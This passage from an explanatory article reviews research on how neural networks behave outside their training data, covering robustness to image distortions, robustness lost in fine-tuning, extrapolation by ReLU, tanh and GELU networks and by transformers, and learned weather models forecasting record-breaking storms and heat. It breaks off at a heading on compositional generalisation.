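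The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a large network pretrained on about two billion web pictures and then trained on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
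| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Digital glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects. After training on two billion web pictures, the network did far better than chance on every distortion, but it did not use all of that information.

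People found the pictures hard too. Nineteen students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The best models did about as well as the best person on the mosaic, glitch and vertical-line pictures, and much better on the other three distortions. When the vertical lines were strongest, people beat every model. These results differ from those of a few years earlier, when people were far more accurate than models on distorted pictures.

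The comparison uses the best model for each condition, so it does not show that any single model matches the best people in every condition. The models and people tended to make mistakes on different pictures, and Li and colleagues think the models probably used background pixels as clues. The study tested 58 image models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the pictures, but not the large multimodal models of 2025 and 2026.

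It is also hard to establish how far LAION-C is from web data. The researchers used a CLIP network's features to measure each dataset's distance from LAION, which was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also note that models do worse on LAION-C, but a test can be hard without being OOD.

### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a general model to one task by training it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. This can undo some of the benefit of varied data. Radford and colleagues found that even fitting a new last layer to CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labels, removed almost all of CLIP's effective robustness. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 75.9% on ImageNetV2, but fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches.

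Fine-tuning all the layers can reduce out-of-distribution accuracy even more. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain that it changes the features of inputs similar to the training examples more than the features of other inputs. The new last layer is fitted to the changed features, so it works poorly with the features of other inputs.

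A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that the right answer is $x_1+x_2$ and that a network computes

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2).$$

Pretraining has found the ideal features, $b_1=b_2=1$, so a last layer of $v=1$ would always give the right answer. But fine-tuning starts with a new last layer at $v=0$, and every fine-tuning example has $x_2=0$. Gradient descent increases both $v$ and $b_1$ until $vb_1=1$. With very small steps, it keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ at its starting value of 1, so training ends at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$. The weight $b_2$ stays at 1 because its gradient is zero whenever $x_2=0$. The network is now right on inputs like the fine-tuning examples, but for $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ it gives 0.79 instead of 1.

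If we train only the last layer, $v$ reaches 1 and the model's predictions are correct for both kinds of input. In practice, pretrained features are rarely ideal for a task, so training only the last layer usually lowers in-distribution accuracy somewhat. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the second stage would change nothing because the loss would already be zero. In their experiments, the two-stage method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning both in-distribution and OOD.

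Another remedy is to average the parameters of the original and fine-tuned networks. Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones and $\alpha$ for a number between 0 and 1. The original network does better under distribution shift and the fine-tuned one does better in-distribution. Because fine-tuning starts from the original network, the two remain close enough that accuracy stays high for the mixtures between them. The averaged network was more accurate than the fine-tuned one under shift and kept its high in-distribution accuracy. It also takes no longer to run than a single network.

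*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to language models that solve mathematics problems. Late in fine-tuning, these models solve more problems on the first attempt, but their attempts become less varied. Averaging an early and a late version of a model combined the early version's variety with the late version's accuracy. This shows that averaging can preserve an ability that fine-tuning erodes, although variety among attempts differs from accuracy under distribution shift.

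## What does a network predict outside the range of its training inputs?

A larger training set covers a wider range of inputs, but that range is still limited. Outside it, the predictions of simple networks continue in a straight line or level off, while networks for images and text tend to give an average answer. These predictions are right only if the true pattern continues in the same way.

### A network fitted to a curve

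Suppose we train a small network to compute $x^2$ from examples with $x$ between −3 and 3. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero unless their weighted sum is positive. With one layer of $m$ such units, the network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\max(0,\,w_ix+b_i).$$

Each unit is zero on one side of the point $x=-b_i/w_i$ and a sloping straight line on the other. A sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the network's graph can bend only at these breakpoints.

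Inside the training range, this hardly matters. If the breakpoints are half a unit apart and the pieces join points on the curve, the largest error is $0.5^2/4$, or about 0.06. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks of fixed width to this curve, using between 5 and 150 examples. More examples cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by improving the placement of the breakpoints, since the number in use rose only from 10 to 12.

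Beyond $x=3$, no training examples guide where the breakpoints go. Past the last breakpoint, no unit switches on or off, so the network's predictions follow a single straight line. If that line matches the value and slope of $x^2$ at $x=3$, which are 9 and 6, the network predicts $9+6(x-3)=6x-9$. At $x=6$ this gives 27 instead of 36. The shortfall is $(x-3)^2$, so at $x=30$ the network predicts 171 instead of 900.

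A network's predictions outside the training range depend on its activation function, the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. The output of a tanh unit approaches 1 or −1 as its input grows, so a network of tanh units levels off at a constant. That constant can differ from the value at the edge of the training range. When Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ with sigmoid units, which are rescaled tanh units, the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although $x^2$ is 9 at the edges of the range. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models, behaved like ReLU. The GELU network predicted about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the correct value is 40,000.

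A ReLU network can predict correctly at any distance outside its training range if the target function is piecewise linear and all its bends lie inside that range, as with $|x|$, which bends only at zero. A sawtooth with 50 teeth is also piecewise linear, but a network trained on three of the teeth will not produce the other 47.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This holds if the model must give exact answers at every distance from the training range. But an approximation can still be useful near the edge of that range, and their GELU network stayed fairly close to $x^2$ as far as $x=6$.

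### Straight lines in every direction

With many inputs, we can ask what happens as we move away from the origin in some direction $v$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and any step $h>0$,

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}\to\beta_v\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from a straight line shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, but the researchers also tested ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, straight lines fitted the networks' predictions with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in every case.

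As expected, the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They continued linear functions only when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or when some inputs had only one sign. If a single input is always positive in training, $x$ and $|x|$ fit equally well, and a ReLU network can represent both. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations are harmful for a similar reason. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of features.

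Networks with other activation functions extrapolated well when their activation function resembled the target function. Tanh networks could continue a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks whose units square their input could continue a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because each extra layer of squaring raises the degree of the polynomial.

### Building the non-linearity into the network

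This explains why earlier graph neural networks could solve some problems on graphs much larger than their training graphs, even though the networks contain ordinary ReLU networks as modules. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by links, and a graph network repeatedly updates the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours.

One such problem is to find the shortest path from a starting node to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating the update

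$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, $w(v,u)$ is the length of the link from $v$ to $u$, and the minimum is over the neighbours of $u$. Suppose that a node has two neighbours at distances 3 and 5, with links of length 4 and 1. The candidate routes have lengths 7 and 6, so the update chooses 6.

If the graph network takes the minimum over neighbours, its module only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the module can still be right when every link is ten times as long as in training. Many graph networks add up the neighbours' contributions instead, so their modules must learn to reproduce the minimum, which is not linear. Both designs can do well within the training range, but Xu and colleagues found that the network with the built-in minimum did better on graphs with unseen sizes, structures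 and link lengths.

The non-linearity can also go into the inputs. In another test, a graph network predicted how bodies move under gravity. When its inputs were masses, positions and velocities, it did not extrapolate well to new masses or distances. The researchers then gave it, for each pair of bodies $u$ and $v$, the quantity

$$\frac{m_v(x_v-x_u)}{\lVert x_v-x_u\rVert^3},$$

where $m$ is mass and $x$ is position. This adds no information, because the original inputs determine it, but it leaves only a linear step to learn, and extrapolation improved. The drawback is that someone has to know the law of gravity already. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right non-linearity often takes expert knowledge or a long search.

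### Falling back on the average

Image networks often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach a constant. The constant is usually close to the best guess that a model could make without seeing the input,

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(c,y_i).$$

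For squared error, $c^*$ is the average label. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data.

The study covered eight datasets, mostly of images, and three loss functions. To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the training data from the new data. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to $c^*$. The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model misclassified. A model is often less confident about its mistakes, which would bring these predictions closer to $c^*$ anyway.

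Predictions can move towards $c^*$ because the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which training tunes to a few directions in the space of features, and unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions. Each layer also adds constants, called biases, that are the same for every input. In trained networks, the biases alone produced an output close to $c^*$. Suppose a network that estimates age from photographs starts from the training average of 40 and adds 35 for one man's face. If blurring the picture shrinks the added amount to 5, the estimate falls from 75 to 45. Such a model would underestimate extremes, such as record-breaking weather.

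The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause mistakes, produced larger signals than normal inputs did and moved the predictions away from $c^*$. When a network estimated age from pictures of faces, blurring the pictures moved its estimates toward $c^*$, but adding scattered noise raised them instead. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

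Developers can sometimes choose a loss function that makes a network fall back on a cautious response when inputs are unfamiliar. In one task, a model could assign a picture to one of ten equally common classes or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. Naming a class without seeing the picture earns an average of $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ points, so abstaining is better. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained and earned fewer points on unfamiliar pictures.

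### How both results can hold

Xu and colleagues study inputs that grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, so an unfamiliar photograph differs in kind from the training pictures without having larger values. The theory that Kang and colleagues develop also assumes inputs of limited size. Rocha and colleagues add that a classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit, and that many networks contain layers that bound their internal signals. They therefore expect outputs to grow without limit mainly in networks that output an unrestricted number and lack such layers.

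Both results can hold in the same network. In directions where the trained weights make the input have little effect, the slope $\beta_v$ may be close to zero, so the straight line is nearly flat. In other directions, a classifier's internal scores can keep growing, which produces very high confidence far from the data.

### Learning a line from examples in the prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn a rule from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to do this with linear functions, $f(x)=ax+b$. Each input gave several values of $x$ with their $f(x)$, followed by a new $x$, and the model had to predict its $f(x)$. In training, $a$, $b$ and $x$ came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

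The researchers then drew $a$ and $b$ from wider bell curves. Two examples are enough to determine a straight line, so a model that had learned the general rule would still predict accurately. The mean squared error was 0.00008 at the training scale, 0.42 when the standard deviation was 4, and 45.35 when it was 10. Part of this rise occurred because larger coefficients produce larger correct answers, but the error also rose relative to the average square of the correct answers, from 0.004% to about 23%.

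Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different items in its input, is part of the cause. It gives each item a score $z_i$ and a weight proportional to $e^{z_i}$. If one score is 4 higher than another, the lower-scoring item gets only $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, as much weight. Large numbers tend to produce large scores in these models, so one large number can get nearly all the weight. In a related task, the model had to judge whether every number in a list was positive. When the list contained the number 70, the model attended almost only to that number and wrongly answered yes, although it could classify the sign of large numbers perfectly when they appeared alone.

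Naim and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. This substantially reduced the errors, but the models still did poorly when both the inputs and the coefficients were far from their training range. A much larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a squared error of 48.02 at the largest scale. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so this result does not measure how well a model can do when it works through the calculation.

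### Many continuations fit the same data

Even a perfect fit leaves the continuation open. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with pairs of functions that nearly agree on the training range and then part. On the range from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, $\sin x$ differs by only about 1% from the polynomial

$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

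At $x=3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Their other pair is $x^2$ and the exponential $4^{x-1}$. Both equal 1 at $x=1$ and 4 at $x=2$ and stay close in between, but at $x=10$ the first is 100 and the second 262,144. The researchers generated noisy data from each function between 1 and 2 and fitted a power law and an exponential. The table compares each fitted curve's extrapolation up to $x=10$ with both functions. The error is the mean absolute error as a percentage of the function's mean absolute value.

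| Source of the data | Fitted curve | Error against $x^2$ | Error against $4^{x-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | Power law | 3.2 | 99.8 |
| $x^2$ | Exponential | over 9,999 | 13.5 |
| $4^{x-1}$ | Power law | 5.6 | 99.8 |
| $4^{x-1}$ | Exponential | over 9,999 | 12.8 |

The power law continued roughly as $x^2$ and the exponential curve continued as an exponential, whichever of the two functions the data came from. The continuation depended much more on the choice of curve than on the data.

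Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what any test inside the training range can achieve. Suppose that two candidate functions differ by $\varepsilon$ on average (as a root mean square) within the range, and that we have $n$ records with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For at least one of the candidates, the chance that a test identifies it correctly when it is the true one is at most

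$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $n=100$, the limit is 60%, little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 records, it is 99%, so more data can help if the candidates differ at all within the range. If they agree exactly there, the limit is 50% however much data we have.

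The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that tests on the training range are sometimes useful. The researchers acknowledge that in the experiments with the two pairs, the noise was too small for the limit to rule anything out. But a lower error within the training range can still accompany a higher error beyond it. In another experiment with periodic functions, features whose frequency was 10% too low had half the error of the correct features within the training range, and about 30 times the error beyond it.

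### Changing the inputs instead of the network

Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on $\sin x$ from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ and tested it from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. Its error was 0.3% within the training range and 155.9% beyond it, where predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. They then trained an identical network on the pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ in place of $x$. Its error was 0.3% in both ranges. The pair gives a position on a circle, and $x=2\pi+1$ lands on the same point as $x=1$, so the test inputs now fall within the training range.

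This example is rather too easy, because one of the new inputs is the answer. In a more convincing test, a transformer had to predict which of 256 labels belonged to each position in a sequence. The labels were random but repeated with a fixed period. With a period of 64, the transformer's error at positions beyond the training range was 98.4% when it received positions in a standard form. The error was zero when it received them as points on a circle with the correct period, which gave it the period but not the labels.

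By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. The researchers fitted models to real data on 1,881 planets outside the solar system that orbit close to their stars, then tested them on 481 that orbit farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, compared with 79.0% for a neural network on the original quantities. A network given the logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, so suitable inputs are not enough if the model doesn't extrapolate in a straight line.

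The same approach also helped on the tumour dataset Camelyon17. Converting every hospital's slides to a common set of stain colours raised the AUC at a new hospital from 0.754 to 0.984. Standardising each image's colour channels worked equally well, so the benefit did not depend on an exact model of the dyes.

### Testing how a model continues

Kepler's laws predict orbits accurately without mentioning force, which Newton's mechanics later supplied. A model that predicts orbits well may therefore have learned Newtonian mechanics or only the shapes of the paths, and accurate predictions of more orbits would not show which. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The test measures a model's inductive bias, meaning its preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.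 The researchers repeatedly fit the model to small artificial datasets consistent with a theory such as Newton's, then examine how it extrapolates from each one. If the model has learned the theory, its predictions should fit the theory's description of the system.

Developers can choose between models by testing them on held-out data from just beyond the training range. Aguilar and colleagues compared this approach with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. In 300 trials on $\sin x$, they used each method to choose among sine and cosine features, two polynomials and the plain input $x$. Cross-validation selected the sine and cosine features in 81.3% of trials, and testing beyond the range selected them in every trial. This test requires labelled data from outside the range, and it cannot detect a change in the pattern that begins farther out.

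## How do models handle events more extreme than any on record?

Weather models trained on past data tend to underestimate events stronger than any in that data, but they can do better if similar events have occurred elsewhere in the world. Weather is a good test of extrapolation because meteorologists also have physics-based models, which do not depend on past extremes in the same way. The question is becoming more urgent because weather records are broken more often as the climate warms.

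### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion to calculate how wind, temperature and other quantities change over time. The same equations apply to a storm of any strength. The model still makes errors, because it must approximate processes smaller than its grid cells, such as individual clouds, and these approximations may work less well in extreme weather than in ordinary weather.

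A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network $M$, whose parameters $\theta$ come from training. If $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere at time $t$, the network predicts

$$x(t+\Delta t)=M(x(t),\theta),$$

where the step $\Delta t$ is usually six or twelve hours. For a five-day forecast with six-hour steps, the model makes 20 such predictions, each starting from the one before.

Learned weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. According to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), its training minimised a weighted average of squared errors over all grid points and variables. Extreme events are rare, so they have little influence on this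 average.

Learned weather models score very well overall. GraphCast, for example, was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures than the usual benchmark, HRES, which is the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies that compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes. For kinds of extreme that the training data include, the evidence mostly favours learned models on temperature and the paths of tropical cyclones, is mixed for heavy rain, and leans towards physics-based models for the intensity of events.

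### Training without strong storms

Climate scientists use the term "grey swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation by removing strong storms from the training data of a learned weather model, FourCastNet. The stronger a tropical cyclone (the category that includes hurricanes and typhoons), the lower the air pressure at its centre. The researchers therefore removed every snapshot from the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-point hurricane scale.

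For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data, and on data from which they had removed a quarter of the snapshots at random while keeping all the strong storms. Another training set lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and another only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five training sets and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, a threshold that corresponds roughly to Category 5.

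The networks trained on the full data forecast these storms fairly well, but somewhat underestimated their strength. Networks trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well, so having less data was not itself a problem. But the networks trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. Forecasts that began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa showed some strengthening at first, which slowed sharply near that limit. Forecasts that began a day after the storm passed the limit showed it weakening.

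In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms reached Category 5, while every forecast from networks trained without them kept the hurricane's central pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on the second group would have expected a much weaker hurricane and had no sign that anything was wrong.

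The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. They also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

Pressures below 988 hPa were still common in the training data outside the tropics, where they occur in a different kind of storm. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and their strongest winds are near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes grow from large-scale temperature contrasts and can have low pressure with fairly light winds. The networks had therefore been trained on similar values, but not on the combination found in a strong tropical cyclone.

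Another possible explanation for the failure is that the networks had not learned the physics of a storm. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV,$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ the speed of the wind around it and $Z$ the height at which the air has a given pressure. The constant $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis effects that balance it. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance. But the networks trained on all the data violated it about as badly and could still forecast strong storms, so the violation does not explain the difference. Forcing a network to obey the rule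 might not help it to forecast storms of unseen strength.

Sun and colleagues ran these tests on only one model, partly because each network took about a week to train on four specialised processors. They expect other learned models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but this is an inference.

### Learning from other regions

Removing strong storms from only one basin did much less harm. The networks predicted that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each basin. Part of the remaining gap in performance may be due to having fewer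 strong storms in training, since the Western Pacific accounts for about half of them.

The same kind of transfer may explain a successful forecast of a real event. On 16 April 2024, as much as 259.5 mm of rain fell in 24 hours in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly a national record. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, say that GraphCast predicted the event well. They suggest that a model may be able to forecast a new event if that event resembles past extremes in other regions. They cite *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), whose title distinguishes this kind of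 transfer, "translocation", from extrapolation.

An event without precedent in one country may therefore resemble events elsewhere that were in a global model's training data. But the Dubai forecast is a single case, and it is hard to know which past events influenced it. The experiment with ocean basins is better evidence for transfer because the researchers controlled the networks' training data.

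### Record heat, cold and wind

To get beyond single cases, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from all the records that fell on land in 2020, excluding Antarctica. They divided the land into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, the heat record is the highest temperature in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017:

$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\in m} x_{s,t},$$

where $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature in that cell at time $t$. Any higher temperature in the same month of 2020 counts as a record-breaking event, and similar definitions apply to cold and wind. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each is one cell at one time, so a large heatwave contributes many records that are not independent of one another.

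The researchers compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models predicted wind speed more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). GraphCast and FuXi also predicted temperature more accurately at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at almost all lead times. The gap was largest for short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. The results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

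The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts during records were not extreme enough. These errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. A model that never forecast a temperature above the old record would show this pattern, since it would be 1°C too low when the record was broken by 1°C and 5°C too low when it was broken by 5°C. The learned models seemed to have a softer version of this limit. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records.

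The models' predictions appeared to be capped by each region's own record, even though a record temperature for Siberia would be ordinary in many other places. The models must therefore be limited in how well they can apply what they learn in one region to another, perhaps because the same temperature arises in different ways in different climates.

Testing a model only on extreme events can be misleading, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record is 39°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38°C, which is 2°C too low if the record is broken. A forecast of 40°C is exactly right if the record is broken but 4°C too high otherwise. If we score only record-breaking days, the 40°C forecast looks better even though its expected squared error is higher.

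Zhang and colleagues checked for this by selecting cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use both predicted a record, instead of cases in which a record was observed. HRES still did better, although there were far fewer such cases. They also found that when GraphCast and HRES caught the same share of the records that occurred, a smaller share of the records HRES predicted were false alarms.

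The main test scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, which could have affected the result. HRES still did better when the researchers scored it and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same analysis. The GraphCast forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, which may have included some extremes that the benchmark treats as new. This would have helped GraphCast, but the version used for the 2018 forecasts did not have this advantage.

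### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

The learned models in that comparison each produce a single forecast. Newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, using about 50 forecasts per storm from each model.

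To score the predicted locations, they turned the positions in each ensemble into a map of probability density, $\hat p_t$, for each time $t$. The score is

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\log \hat p_t(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the storm's observed position and $\mathcal T$ is the set of times. A lower score means that the ensemble gave more probability to the place where the storm actually was. For the 2025 storms, the average was 12.13 for FGN and 13.06 for the physics-based ensemble. The difference of 0.93 means that FGN typically gave the true position about $e^{0.93}$, or 2.5, times as much probability density. FGN had the better score for about 90% of the 41 storms that the researchers could score.

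The learned ensembles FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, especially at short and intermediate lead times. Their forecast ranges also tended to be too narrow, so the real wind fell outside them too often. The physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%.

The weak winds in FGN and GenCast may come from their training data rather than from an inability to extrapolate. ERA5 also underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, and the two models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses. Both models did reproduce the tendency of wind to rise as pressure falls. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis.

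The study included all storms that reached hurricane strength, so it did not test whether the models can forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data. Its results on storm location agree with those of the FourCastNet experiment, in which removing strong storms from the training data did not affect the predicted tracks.

### Generating storms beyond a limit

A learned model can produce events beyond a limit in its training data, at least if users ask for an extreme one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a model that creates hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas. It starts from the first hours of a real storm and a description of the storm to generate, such as how long it should last and how heavy its rain should become. Engineers could use such storms to test flood defences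 when the local rainfall record is short.

The researchers withheld from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from that storm's initial rainfall and a general description of an extreme storm based on the training data. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and peak rainfall.

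For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rainfall. Across 64 versions, the median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. One version in ten exceeded about 460 mm. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, so Tsao and colleagues advise correcting this bias before using it to estimate how often such storms occur.

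This result is compatible with FourCastNet's failure. StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model must work out from the current weather that a storm will become extreme. StormGen's task may also have required less extrapolation. The boundary applied to combinations of duration and peak rainfall, so the training data could still contain storms that were very long or very intense but not both.

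### Combining learned and physics-based models

A common remedy for rare events is to give them more weight in training. Sun and colleagues point out that this cannot help with events that never occur in the training data, for the same reason that importance weights fail outside the support of the training distribution. They consider adding strong storms simulated by physics-based models to the training data more promising. Another approach is to combine neural networks and physics-based models in one system. Messori and colleagues report in their review that such hybrids delivered some of the largest and most consistent improvements.

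NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion and adds learned corrections. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used it to look for small changes in the weather of September 2022 that would have turned Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which hit the east coast of the United States in 2012. They found a version of Fiona that turned towards the same coast and whose pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. The result does not establish how likely such a storm is, and none of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close to it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

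Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, estimated how often rare heatwaves occur in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They trained a network on 100 years of PlaSim's simulated weather, but when they used it alone to simulate heatwaves, it gave the wrong frequencies even for events that recur every few decades.

The same network worked well for guiding PlaSim simulations. The researchers ran 400 of them and regularly used the network to forecast which were heading towards a heatwave. They copied those simulations and stopped others, then used a form of importance weighting to correct the probabilities for this selection. The estimates were accurate for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations gave accurate estimates only up to about once in 50 years.

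The network only had to rank the simulations, and PlaSim's equations produced the heatwaves. The method can therefore work despite errors in the network that would make heatwave statistics from the network itself unusable. Its estimates describe PlaSim's climate, however, so how well they match the real climate depends on how accurate PlaSim is.

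## Can networks recombine known parts and carry procedures further than they practised?

Networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts if training has shown each part in enough different combinations, or if their design makes them treat a part the same way wherever it occurs. Otherwise, a network that is almost perfect on familiar combinations can score close to zero on new ones. With a suitable design, networks can also add numbers several times longer than any in training. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations compositional generalisation, and the ability to handle longer problems length generalisation.

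### The argument from systematicity

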